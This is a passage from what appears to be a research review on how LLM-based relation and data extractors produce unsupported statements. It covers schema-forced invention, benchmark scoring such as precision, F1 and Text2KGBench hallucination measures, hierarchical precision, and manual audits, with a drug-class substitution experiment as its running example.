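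This result counts against a crude version of the recall explanation, but it doesn't rule out recall in ordinary extraction. A document about an invented space programme contains few names that could prompt a model to recall the Apollo landings, whereas a paper on ACE inhibitors contains the words associated with lisinopril. Tighidet and colleagues also varied the share of names they replaced. Accuracy fell as the share rose towards half, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. One would expect this pattern if the remaining familiar names were misleading the models, since a fully invented document has none.

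They also asked questions that the document did not answer, to which the correct response was to say so. If models invented answers because of recall, they would have answered more of these questions about the real documents, where they had something to remember. There was a slight hint of this, but the differences were small and went in both directions. Inventing an answer when the document has none therefore needs a separate explanation.

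### Fields with nothing to fill them

In many extraction tasks, the correct answer is usually that there is nothing to extract, because most pairs of entities in a text are unrelated and most fields in a long schema don't apply. In *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, sentences from scientific papers and asked how two marked terms were related. The permitted answers included "no relation", which was correct for 1,475 pairs. The model gave that answer for 45 of them and assigned a relation to the other 1,430, an error rate of 96.9%.

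This finding fits a trained tendency to give an answer. Recalled names can't explain it, because both terms were in the sentence, and neither can a missing option, because the model was free to say that the terms were unrelated. A test that leaves out unrelated pairs can hide the problem. When Yang and colleagues scored the model only on pairs that had a relation, its precision was 38.5%. Adding the unrelated pairs cut precision to 16.2% but hardly changed recall.

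The team then built a system that simplifies each sentence, uses a model retrained with rewards for correct relations, and reviews all the answers for a sentence together. Its average error rate on unrelated pairs across eight datasets was 7.9%. These changes can greatly reduce the tendency, but because the comparison introduced all three at once, it cannot show how much the training contributed.

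In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) isolated the effect of the form. He asked thirteen models how people had reacted to social media posts. The input included counts of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, so nobody could answer the question from it. Each model answered about the same posts in three formats: ordinary prose, a form in which every field could be left empty or marked "insufficient evidence", and a form whose required fields allowed neither. The required fields included a sentiment chosen from a fixed list and a minimum number of themes. The table gives the percentage of answers that described a reaction anyway, usually out of 40.

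| Model | Prose | Form that allows a blank | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (mostly refused) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (always refused) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Seven other open models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

The schema clearly caused GPT-5.5 to invent content. In prose it nearly always pointed out that there were no replies to describe, but on the required form it always described some. Usman concludes more broadly that the form itself causes hallucination, but the evidence for this is weaker. Most of the open models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, already invented a reaction in prose, so the form could add little. The required form also had no way to say that there were no replies, so a model could only invent something or break the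 format, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did every time. This makes a 100% invention rate less surprising, but many real schemas have the same limitation.

The same study shows that invented values are most likely in fields that must be filled from a fixed list. In a second set of inputs, GPT-5.5 had to supply the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quotation from support tickets for phone calls that had no transcript. It invented a sentiment for all 20 tickets, typically "frustrated" for a customer with a high-priority ticket and several earlier calls, because the list of sentiments had no option for missing information. It invented complaints for three tickets and a quotation for none, because it could write "no quote available" in a field that accepted free text. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

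Results from one subject may not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a crowd's reaction in 90% of the trials with required fields but never invented a customer's feelings. Usman suggests that safety training may treat making up one person's words as more harmful than describing a crowd, and notes that asking for a direct quotation makes the fabrication more obvious. Nobody has run the same comparison on medical papers, where a required field might be a dose or the number of participants.

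Wadhwa, DeYoung and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Extracting Interventions, Outcomes, and Findings from RCT Reports with LLMs*, used 1,964 abstracts of randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides which patients receive a treatment, to train Flan-T5, a small language model, to list each trial's treatments, outcomes and results. They then ran the model on more than 650,000 papers from a database of trials. Some of these papers were in the database by mistake and did not report trials, and for those the model invented treatments, outcomes and findings.

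*Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025), a review updated as new studies appear, repeats this finding as a warning about models tuned on trials. The original evidence is a single sentence without a count, so it doesn't show how often the error happens. The error is still plausible, because a model trained only on trials has had little practice at reporting that there is no trial. The team's own tests could not have revealed the problem either, because the team had removed documents without any labelled results from the test set. The review also cites cases in which untuned models made up participant numbers, so tuning is not a necessary condition.

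The invented crowd reactions show that a model can supply a detail it does not remember. The researcher made up the post, so the model had no memory of replies to it. But the model has learned how people usually respond to such posts, or what a trial report usually contains, and this is enough to fill a field plausibly. These general expectations are also background knowledge, but they will produce statements that are false as well as unsupported more often than memories of particular facts will.

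### Instructions, examples and permission to leave a blank

Telling the model to extract only what is stated is the obvious remedy, but it did not prevent the lisinopril error. Usman tested a similar approach, instructing models not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no evidence of a reaction. In prose, in an earlier version of the task, this cut invented reactions from 39% of answers to 4%.

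On the form with required fields, the instruction made no difference to four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, went from inventing every answer to inventing none, by leaving all the fields empty. Claude Opus 4.8 mostly refused with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials, and ten inventions out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 75%, so the test may have missed a modest effect. More importantly, the form did not permit what the models were instructed to do. Usman reports no results for the instruction together with a form that allows blanks, which is the combination a developer would want to try.

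When a blank was allowed, the invention rate fell from 100% to zero for GPT-5.5 and from 100% to 60% for Gemma 4 26B. The other open models still invented answers at least 92% of the time. A further test ruled out an inability to produce the required wording as the reason. Software restricted five open models to output that fitted the form, with "insufficient evidence" among the permitted values. In 40 trials each, none used a blank for the sentiment, the themes or the typical reaction. Two marked the level of controversy as "insufficient evidence", 12 times in all, after describing in detail a reaction that they had not seen.

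Developers therefore cannot assume that a model will leave an optional field empty when it should. Newer models have since replaced the stronger ones in this study, and the result for an open model of a few billion parameters is weak evidence about how the newer ones behave. But small models are attractive for this kind of work because they are cheap and can run inside a hospital.

Allowing a model to leave a blank can also lose correct answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions with "Unknown" added as a possible answer. It then repeated true-or-false questions that a model had answered "Unknown", this time without that option. The forced answers were more accurate than chance overall, so some of the "Unknown" replies had concealed a usable answer. These were not extraction tasks,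 but an extractor could plausibly lose facts in the same way. A fair test of a "not reported" value therefore has to count how many correct facts are lost as well as how many invented ones are prevented.

How a test scores blanks also affects what developers aim for. Two benchmarks, both called *ExtractBench* (2026), address this. The one for business documents gives credit for leaving a field empty when the document has no value for it, and an invented value there lowers both precision and recall. This removes the advantage of guessing in the simple exam described earlier. The one for complex structured extraction distinguishes omissions from inventions, because an omission loses a true fact while an invention may add a false one.

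Giving credit for correct blanks can make a poor model score well if most fields are empty. Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography Reports?*, studied 1,342 Portuguese reports on examinations of the heart's arteries. Each report had ten possible fields for two measures of blood flow, and on average fewer than three had a value. A program that left every field empty would get more than 70% of them right. The team therefore scored separately whether a model detected that a value was present and whether the value was correct, and treated an invented measurement as a worse error than a missed one.

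This study also bears on whether models copy from the examples in their prompts. Six open models received either no examples, three ordinary example reports, or three examples with impossible measurements. If an impossible value appears in the output, the model must have copied it from the prompt, and a program can delete it because no real measurement falls in that range. If copying had been a major source of error, using these examples and deleting the copied values should have noticeably improved the results. Morgado and colleagues found no significant improvement from any change in the prompts, and the best score came from a Llama model without examples.

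That is mild evidence against copying, for one narrow kind of number. Yang and colleagues give an example that suggests copying. Their prompt included a sentence with two language-processing tasks, part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition, labelled as being compared. The model then gave the same label to a sentence about applying a method to one task "instead of" the other, where the correct answer was "no relation". The case is not entirely clear, since "instead of" does contrast the two tasks. Neither study tested whether examples influence how specific an answer is, an effect that could have produced the lisinopril error.

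Asking for evidence may help more than a warning. Wadhwa and colleagues trained one version of their model to quote the passage supporting each result and another to give only the result. The version that quoted evidence had higher precision (75% against 49%) and higher recall (48% against 36%). The model was small and specially trained, so the comparison doesn't show that adding "quote your source" to a prompt would have as large an effect on a current model.

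### A test of specificity

None of these experiments varies how specific the text is. Tighidet and colleagues replaced a person with a person and a number with a number, and Wang and colleagues replaced an organisation with an organisation. *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials* (2024) defines its replacements more carefully, by a name's type and its role in a relation, but it also exchanges one name for another. These experiments can show that a model recalls facts, but not how often the name of a class leads it to write the name of a member of that class.

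A suitable experiment would be simple to run. It would take one sentence and change only the term for the drug:

| Version of the sentence | Correct output | What a wrong drug name would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| An ACE inhibitor caused angio-oedema in two patients | ACE inhibitor | The model replaced the class with a member |
| Perindopril caused angio-oedema in two patients | perindopril | The model replaced even a name that the text states |
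| A morvexan (an invented class) caused angio-oedema in two patients | morvexan | The model wanted a particular drug, and had no member of the class to recall |

If background knowledge causes the substitutions, they should be common in the ACE inhibitor version and rare in the other two, and the model should usually substitute the best-known drug in the class. Repeating the test with other drug classes would check the prediction about the best-known drug, since some classes have one very common drug and others have several.

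The schema explanation, by contrast, predicts that relabelling the field from "drug" to "drug or drug class" would reduce the errors in both versions. The label "drug" may seem to call for a single drug, so the model might produce one even for the invented class. To test the influence of examples, the researchers would run everything twice, once with examples that name single drugs and once with examples that name classes. Three sentences, two field labels and two sets of examples make 12 conditions. Adding an option to leave the field blank would not help much, because the text contains a correct answer and the model's error is to narrow it.

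The researchers would need to score the model's raw reply so that they do not count entity-linking errors as substitutions. They would also need to count narrower, broader and unrelated terms separately, because a score that only records "wrong" would not distinguish a substitution from a misspelling.

The main practical question is how many sentences to use. If substitutions occur in 1% of cases, a test with 100 sentences has a 37% chance of finding none (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 sentences, that chance falls to about 5%. Twelve conditions with 300 sentences each require 3,600 short extractions per model, which is a small job for a current system, although comparing two low rates would take more. The team should then repeat the test with whole abstracts, since Fouilhé and colleagues found that models follow a longer passage more closely than a single sentence. A rate measured on isolated sentences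 might therefore overestimate the rate for the papers that extractors process.

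## Benchmarks with reference answers: counting unsupported statements

Extraction benchmarks measure how often a model makes mistakes on ordinary text, unlike experiments on altered text. Developers need these counts to choose between extractors. Each benchmark pairs texts with reference answers, which are the statements that annotators have listed as correct for each text. A program counts the differences between a model's output and the reference answers. Only some of these differences are unsupported statements, so a low score does not by itself mean that a model hallucinates.

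### Precision, recall and F1

A true positive (TP) is an extracted statement that matches a reference answer. A false positive (FP) is an extracted statement that matches none, and a false negative (FN) is a reference answer that the model failed to extract. The standard scores combine these counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

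F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot score well by extracting everything or almost nothing.

Suppose that annotators listed five statements for an abstract, and a model extracts six, of which three match. Precision is 3/6 = 0.50, recall is 3/5 = 0.60 and F1 is 0.55. The three false positives may have different causes. In one, the model missed a negation and recorded a side effect that the abstract reports as absent. In another, it replaced a drug class with a single drug. The third is a side effect that the abstract reports but the annotators overlooked. Half of the output counts as wrong, but only a third is unsupported, and only a sixth contains a name from outside the text. If the annotators added the missing statement to their list, precision and recall would both rise to 0.67 without any change in the model.

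Incomplete reference answers therefore lower measured precision. Suppose the annotators listed a share c of the correct statements, and the model is equally likely to find the ones they listed and the ones they missed. Measured precision is then c times the true precision, while recall is unaffected. If c is 0.6, a model whose statements are 90% correct has a measured precision of 54%.

Reference answers can also include statements that the text does not support, such as the automatically paired statement that Chuck Sheetz directed *Welcome to Eltingville*. If a model outputs such a fact from its training, the unsupported statement counts as a true positive.

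### SPIRES on chemicals and diseases

Caufield and colleagues tested SPIRES, the system that produced the lisinopril error, on the BC5CDR dataset. Its test set has 500 abstracts and 1,066 reference statements of the form "chemical induces disease". Each chemical and disease has an identifier from MeSH (Medical Subject Headings), a vocabulary for indexing medical papers. The team did not train a model for the task, and tested the models on both whole abstracts and abstracts split into pieces.

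| Model | Input | Precision | Recall | F-score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Abstract in pieces | 0.43 | 0.39 | 41.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | Whole abstract | 0.63 | 0.26 | 36.64 |
| GPT-4 | Whole abstract | 0.69 | 0.32 | 43.80 |

The best result was slightly below the average of the 18 teams in the original competition. The two GPT-3.5 rows matter more for a knowledge base, because splitting the abstracts raised the F-score but also raised the share of extracted statements without a match from 37% to 57%. A developer who chose the set-up with the higher F-score would have stored far more statements that needed checking.

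In the best run, 31% of the statements did not match the reference answers, which is roughly 150 of 490 statements, calculated from the precision and recall. If the reference answers are themselves supported, at most 31% of the statements were unsupported. The true share was lower because some of the unmatched statements were right. For example, SPIRES extracted from one abstract that the drugs cromakalim and pinacidil induce vasodilation, a widening of the blood vessels. The paper's title reports this, but the reference answers do not include it.

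Caufield and colleagues presume that the annotators forgot these statements. Another explanation is that the task asked for diseases and vasodilation is a normal bodily process, so the annotators may have left it out on purpose. Either way, the benchmark counts a supported statement as an error. (The paper calls these cases false negatives, but an extracted statement with no match is a false positive.)

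Later work on the same dataset found similar results. *A Benchmark for End-to-End Zero-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with LLMs* (Brokman, Ai and colleagues, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on seven biomedical datasets. On BC5CDR, F1 was 45.6 for GPT-4, 43.7 for o1 and 50.2 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. About half of the extracted statements did not match the reference answers. But the researchers examined the errors and found that the models rarely wrote names absent from the text, and that false positives were often correct relations the annotators had missed. They give no counts for either finding.

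Many other errors concerned where a name begins and ends, including two that would not mislead a reader. In one, a model extracted "methamphetamine-induced psychosis" as the disease that methamphetamine causes, and the program marked the statement as wrong because the reference answer was "psychosis". In the other, the model wrote "interleukin-10" where the text had "interleukin (IL)-10".

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Brokman and colleagues found that three earlier extraction methods each calculated F1 differently, then introduced their own rule. The gap between SPIRES's 43.80 and GPT-OSS-120B's 50.2 may therefore partly reflect differences in scoring.

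Changes in the annotations and the procedure can make a much larger difference. Building on BC5CDR, Chen, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Prompting large language models to extract chemical‒disease relation precisely and comprehensively*, re-annotated 200 articles and distinguished chemicals that induce a disease from those that treat it. When models only extracted the relations, F1 was about 50%. Having the model also judge whether different names meant the same thing added about 20 points. A separate program trained to find chemical and disease names added about 10 more, and the best score, with GPT-4, was 87%. However, the annotators had used GPT-4 to help them understand the articles, so the reference answers may favour its readings.

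### A search for missing names

Text2KGBench, the benchmark that pairs single sentences with small ontologies, has measures aimed at hallucination itself. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues define three:

- Subject hallucination is the share of triples whose subject appears neither in the sentence nor among the ontology's concepts.
- Object hallucination is the same share for objects.
- Relation hallucination is the share of triples whose relation is not on the ontology's list.

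The program first reduces the words in subjects and objects to their stems, so that "American" matches "America", and then searches for the whole name as a string of characters. Relations must match exactly.

The relation hallucination score measures whether a model uses the ontology's names for relations, which has little to do with whether the source text supports the statement. In one example, the source sentence named Walt Disney as a co-director of a film, and the model wrote that he "directed" it. The program counted this as a hallucination because the ontology's name for the relation is "director".

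The table below applies the test to four outputs, assuming an ontology with the concepts "drug" and "disease" and the relations "induces" and "treats". In the NATO example, only the subject is relevant.

| Source | Extracted | Test result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title about angio-oedema and an "angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitor" | (lisinopril, induces, angio-oedema) | Subject flagged | No |
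| The same title | (ACE inhibitor, induces, angio-oedema) | Subject flagged | Yes |
| A sentence that mentions NATO | "North Atlantic Treaty Organization" as subject | Subject flagged | Yes |
| The same title as above | (angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitor, treats, angio-oedema) | Nothing flagged | No |

The test catches the substitution but also flags harmless abbreviations and expansions. It misses the last error, a triple that records a side effect as a treatment, because both names are in the title and the relation is on the list.

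A larger ontology could make the test miss the lisinopril error too, because the test accepts any name that appears among the ontology's concepts. This rule does little harm in Text2KGBench, where the concepts are general types such as "film" and "award". But medical ontologies usually list individual drugs as concepts. With such an ontology, the program would find "lisinopril" and accept the triple. A developer who borrows the test for medical papers should search for names only in the text.

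### What the 2023 scores showed

Text2KGBench has two parts. One matches 13,474 Wikipedia sentences with Wikidata facts, and the other has 4,860 sentences from WebNLG, a collection in which people checked that each sentence expresses the facts paired with it. According to *AutoOntic* (2026), which uses the benchmark, the test portions have 4,062 and 2,014 sentences. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues also selected 939 Wikidata test sentences in which a person could easily find the fact, and wrote 174 sentences about invented people and things, such as an actor in "The Fake Movie".

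They tested two open models, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-LoRA-13B. The results are now of historical interest, but they show how the measures behave.

| Model and test sentences | Precision | F1 | Subject hallucination | Relation hallucination | Object hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all Wikidata | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Vicuna, selected Wikidata | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
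| Vicuna, invented | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Alpaca-LoRA, selected Wikidata | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Alpaca-LoRA, invented | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Vicuna, WebNLG | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

On all the Wikidata sentences, most of Vicuna's triples did not match a reference answer, but the program flagged only 17% of subjects and 17% of objects. Many of the unmatched triples must therefore have used names from the sentence, either in a wrong relation or in a correct statement missing from the reference answers.

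Some subjects were probably flagged because of flaws in the sentences. One sentence in the full set refers only to "the film", but its reference answer names *Working Girl*, so a model that gave the expected answer would count as hallucinating. Vicuna's subject hallucination was 0.17 on the full set and 0.11 on the selected sentences, which exclude such cases.

If recalled facts caused the hallucinations, the models should have hallucinated less on the invented sentences than on the selected sentences, which are the fair comparison. Vicuna's subject hallucination rate fell by four points, and its object hallucination rate did not change. This is weak evidence of any difference, because in a sample of 174, chance can move a rate of 0.14 by about five points either way. Alpaca-LoRA's object hallucination rate rose from 0.17 to 0.26, which is harder to attribute to chance. That rise counts against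 recalled facts as the main cause, and it fits the later finding of Tighidet and colleagues that models read invented material less accurately.

The benchmark also reduces the effect of incomplete reference answers by calculating precision only on relations that appear in them. This avoids penalizing a model for extracting a correct extra fact, but it also leaves some inventions unpenalized. For example, Vicuna's claim that *American Born Chinese* is set in San Francisco would not lower its precision unless the reference answers included a setting, although the search for missing names does detect it.

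### Newer models

*Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text* (Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues, September 2026) reports scores for a system built on Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The system extracts triples with three different prompts and then filters them. Its object hallucination was 0.16 on WebNLG and 0.05 on Wikidata, against Vicuna's 0.28 and 0.17. Its subject hallucination was the same as Vicuna's, at 0.12 on WebNLG and 0.17 on Wikidata. Its F1 was much higher than Vicuna's, at 0.69 and 0.54.

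The newer system had two advantages in this comparison. The researchers trained it on the benchmark's training data, while Vicuna had only a prompt with a worked example. Its filters also check whether names resemble words in the text, which is close to what the hallucination measures test. On Wikidata, the filters cut object hallucination from 0.15 to 0.05 but raised subject hallucination from 0.10 to 0.17. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the increase to the last filter, which keeps triples with loosely matching names.

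Loose matching is risky with drug names. That filter's threshold for objects is a spelling similarity of 0.55. Changing "lisinopril" to "perindopril" takes four single-letter edits, and the longer word has 11 letters, so their similarity is 1 − 4/11 = 0.64. A text about perindopril could therefore count as containing lisinopril. *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* reports the opposite problem, false alarms, from using the same kind of spelling distance to look for hallucinations. Raising the threshold to catch more substitutions also produces more false alarms.

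Tiwari and colleagues' system had its highest subject hallucination rate, 0.54, on sentences about musical works. They attribute this to the system choosing a related type, such as an album instead of a single, when the benchmark requires an exact match. But the 2023 definition involves searching for names, not comparing types. If the two teams calculated the measure differently, their rates are not strictly comparable.

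In *Text2KGBench-LettrIA*, Plu, Moreno Escobar and colleagues tested larger models on a revised version of the benchmark. They re-annotated all 4,860 WebNLG sentences, partly because the original annotators had not kept strictly to the text. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a relation hallucination rate of zero, but their F1 for relations was only 0.71. The best of the trained open models, a version of Mistral Small 3.2, had a higher F1 (0.83) and also a higher hallucination rate (about 1%).

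These results are compatible because Plu and colleagues count a hallucination only when a model uses a type or relation that is not in the ontology. A model could connect the wrong people in every sentence and still score zero hallucinations, as long as it used permitted relations. The zero scores show that the models follow a schema well.

Ilves, Barbu and Übi (2026) tested more recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on DocRED, a dataset of longer texts. They measured F1, adherence to the schema and consistency between runs. None of these measures separates unsupported statements from other errors, so they cannot give a hallucination rate.

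### Scoring a class and its member

Exact identifier matching treats a drug class and a drug in that class as two different identifiers. If the reference answer is (ACE inhibitor, induces, angio-oedema) and the model extracts the same statement about lisinopril, which is an ACE inhibitor, the program counts one false positive and one false negative. It would count the same two errors if the model had extracted aspirin, which is not an ACE inhibitor. An F1 score therefore penalises over-specific substitution but cannot show how often it happens.

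Matching by identifier can also miss a change of meaning. Chen and colleagues give the example of "visual field loss" and "visual field constriction", which share a MeSH identifier and so count as the same disease. Their step for judging synonyms allows looser matches. They note that an article may use "chronic liver disease" and "liver disease" for the same condition. This is often true, but a model that accepts this pair as equivalent might also accept a narrower term that the article does not support.

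Annotation rules can penalise answers that are more specific than the text. Under Plu and colleagues' guidelines, Paris is a "place" if a sentence says only that a company was founded in "Paris, France", and a "city" only if the sentence calls it one. A model that writes "city" from background knowledge is marked wrong, even though Paris is a city. But the score does not separate this error from other wrong types.

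The same team arranged the ontology's types into a hierarchy and propose a measure called hierarchical precision, which would give credit for a correct broader type. One common way to calculate such a measure compares sets of terms. Let A(x) be the term x together with all the broader terms above it. For an extracted term e and a reference term r:

Hierarchical precision = |A(e) ∩ A(r)| / |A(e)|

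Hierarchical recall = |A(e) ∩ A(r)| / |A(r)|

Suppose an ontology places lisinopril under ACE inhibitor, ACE inhibitor under blood-pressure drug, and blood-pressure drug under drug. The reference term is "ACE inhibitor".

| Extracted term | Hierarchical precision | Hierarchical recall |
|---|---|---|
| ACE inhibitor | 1 | 1 |
| lisinopril | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1 |
| blood-pressure drug | 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
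| antibiotic (directly under drug) | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

Precision falls when a term is too narrow, and recall falls when it is too broad, so the two scores together distinguish an over-specific substitution from a vague answer. The penalty for lisinopril is small, though, and shrinks as the ontology gets deeper. If A(r) had ten terms, lisinopril would have a precision of 10/11, or 0.91. A system that often replaced classes with members would therefore look nearly perfect, whereas exact matching would give those statements no credit. Developers of knowledge bases would learn more from a separate count of terms that are narrower than the source.

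Other forms of partial credit use a single number for both over-specific and over-general answers. A score based only on the number of links between two terms gives "lisinopril" and "blood-pressure drug" the same credit, since each is one link from "ACE inhibitor". But if the source mentions an ACE inhibitor without naming it, only the broader term is supported. Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues keep more of the information by reporting several measures for wrong objects, including class similarity and a separate estimate of hallucination.

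Similarity of wording can be even more misleading. Ghanem and Cruz (2025), in *Enhancing Knowledge Graph Construction*, accept a set of extracted triples as a match if a language model rates its wording as more than 95% similar to the reference answers. This sensibly treats "plays for" as equivalent to "member of sports team". But in one of their examples, the reference answers are that the company Mitie has its headquarters in Bristol and is listed on the London Stock Exchange. The model's output is that Mitie was founded in Bristol and in the United Kingdom, with no mention of the stock exchange. This output passed with a similarity of 95.95%.

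Ghanem and Cruz also count hallucinations, but they compare the output with the reference answers rather than with the text. Any extra entity or relation counts as a hallucination, even a correct one that the annotators missed, so their hallucination rate has the same weakness as precision.

### Scores without reference answers

Some researchers compare statements directly with the source, which avoids the problem of incomplete reference answers. Most of them search the source for the names in each statement. *TextMineX* (2025), on reports about clearing landmines, requires each name to appear in the report as an unbroken string. This rule would reject "large coronary vessels" if the text says "large and small coronary vessels".

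*LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) uses a similar search and gives two examples of what it flags. One is the subject "The Group", which a model inferred although the passage does not contain those words. The other is the relation "driven by", which appears in the passage but is not in the ontology. Flagging the second helps keep a database consistent, but calling it a hallucination wrongly suggests that the model misread the passage.

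Misra, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) attempt a fuller comparison in *KGCQual*. Their program finds the noun phrases and verbs in a sentence and builds an "ideal graph" from them, with the nouns as points and the verbs as links. It then scores how far the extracted triples differ from this graph, from 0 (perfect) to 1, giving equal weight to nouns and verbs.

KGCQual can detect a lost negation, which the search for missing names cannot. One test sentence says that a company did not receive regulatory approval or secure funding. An older extractor, ClausIE, recorded that it had done both. Lower scores are better, and this extraction scored 0.19, close to perfect, until the researchers added a penalty for mismatched negation, which raised the score to 0.58.

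KGCQual is much weaker at detecting additions. It checks whether each noun in the sentence has a match in the triples, but not whether the triples contain nouns that the sentence lacks. If a model replaces "ACE inhibitor" with "lisinopril", the score gets worse because a noun from the sentence is missing. If the model extracts the correct triple and adds a second one about lisinopril, no noun is missing. The addition even improves the score, because the formula for verbs subtracts the number of extracted relations from the number expected. For the sentence "An ACE inhibitor caused angio-oedema", the printed formulas give the correct triple alone a score of 0, and the correct triple plus the unsupported one a score of −0.25. Lower is better, so the output with the hallucination scores better unless the software prevents scores below zero.

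The published scores also need careful interpretation. On WebNLG, the human-written triples scored 0.16, ClausIE 0.22, and three language models between 0.28 and 0.33 (lower is better). On a second dataset, the paper gives GPT-4o mini 0.24 in one table, slightly better than the human-written triples, and 0.55 in another, the worst of all the systems, although both tables use the same weighting of nouns and verbs. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not test whether a triple preserves the meaning of the sentence.

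## Manual audits: how often extracted statements lack support

Benchmark scores depend on a list of expected answers. In a manual audit, a person compares each extracted statement with the passage it came from. The auditor can accept a correct statement that a benchmark's annotators overlooked, and can reject a true statement that the passage does not support. The work is slow, so audits usually cover a few dozen to a few thousand statements. Each team also defines its own error categories, and the lisinopril statement could fit almost any of them.

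### An early study of ChatGPT

*Evaluating ChatGPT's Information Extraction Capabilities* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023), one of the earlier audits, tested that year's ChatGPT on 14 datasets. The model had to extract an answer, such as the relation between two names, and explain its choice. On nearly every dataset, experts judged more than 95% of the explanations faithful to the original text. Relation extraction had the lowest rates, at 90.0% when the model chose from a fixed list of relations and 93.8% when it had no list.

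These rates are for explanations, not extracted statements. The experts judged only the explanations of correct answers. In relation extraction, only 14.9% of the sampled answers from the fixed list were correct, so this excluded most of the output. The team usually sampled about 200 items per dataset. If it did so here, the experts judged about 30 explanations and found three unfaithful. Unsupported statements are more likely among the wrong answers, which nobody checked for faithfulness.

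When the model had no list, the experts also voted on whether each answer was "reasonable in light of the input and background knowledge". An expert who knows that lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor could accept the lisinopril statement under this rule. On one dataset of relations between marked names, the experts judged 84.3% of these answers reasonable, whereas 43.3% of answers matched the reference labels when the model chose from a fixed list. The model gave different answers in the two set-ups, so the looser rule explains only part of the gap.

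### Judging a triple in three parts

In *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026) audited extracted statements. Their system, TRACE-KG, builds a knowledge graph without a ready-made ontology. It splits a document into pieces of 100 to 200 tokens and has a language model list the entities in each piece. It then merges entities that appear to be the same and extracts relations between them. Each relation keeps a link to the piece it came from.

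For the audit, GPT-5 turned 25 articles into graphs. The articles came from a benchmark that pairs each one with facts drawn from it. To check a fact, software retrieves part of the graph, and a language model assesses whether that part supports the fact. Of the 375 checks, 91.4% passed. The researchers took 32 relations from checks that passed and 32 from checks that failed. About 32 checks failed in total, so the second group may cover all of them.

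The researchers then manually compared the subject, relation and object of each triple with the linked text. They do not say how many people did this. The table shows how many of the 96 parts in each group fell into each category.

| Category | Meaning | Checks that passed | Checks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | The text states it explicitly and accurately | 88 | 77 |
| Over-generalized | Correct, but less specific than the text | 6 | 9 |
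| Distorted | In the text, but with a changed meaning | 2 | 6 |
| Hallucinated | No basis in the text | 0 | 4 |

The categories include one for output that is too general but none for output that is too specific. If a model were given the title about an ACE inhibitor and extracted "lisinopril" as the subject, one judge might choose "hallucinated" because the title doesn't mention lisinopril. Another might choose "distorted" because the title mentions the drug's class and the model changed its meaning. Both choices fit the definitions, so readers cannot tell from the published counts whether any over-specific substitutions occurred.

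Both judges would mark the other two parts of the triple as supported, because the title links a drug to angio-oedema. A statement that should not be in the database would therefore count as two successes and one failure.

For this reason, the share of faulty parts understates the share of faulty triples. In the group from failed checks, 5 subjects, 9 relations and 5 objects were faulty. Depending on how much these faults overlapped, they affected 9 to 19 triples, or 28% to 59%, compared with 20% of the parts. In the group from passed checks, the range is 4 to 8 triples, or 13% to 25%, compared with 8% of the parts.

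The sample is also too small to establish that invention is very rare. The 32 triples from the passed checks contained no inventions. If a share p of all triples contained an invented part, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 32 would be (1 − p)³², which is still 5% when p is 8.9%. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of almost 9%. Using all 96 parts in the formula would lower that limit to 3.1%, but the three parts of a triple are not independent, because they come from the same reading of the same text. For the failed checks, 4 inventions in 96 parts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6% to 10%, which also treats the parts as independent.

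The sampling may also have missed some invented triples. The software looked for triples that resembled facts in the articles, so it would seldom retrieve one about a subject that the article never mentions.

A separate audit of TRACE-KG examined how the system merges entities. A wrong merge could produce an over-specific statement even if the model read every text correctly. For example, if such a system merged "ACE inhibitor" in one paper with "lisinopril" in another, every statement about ACE inhibitors could become a statement about lisinopril. The researchers ran TRACE-KG on three related technical standards and checked 249 of its decisions about which entities were the same. They judged 222 correct. In 11 cases the system had merged different things, and in 16 it had wrongly altered an entity's details.

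### Related to the evidence but not stated in it

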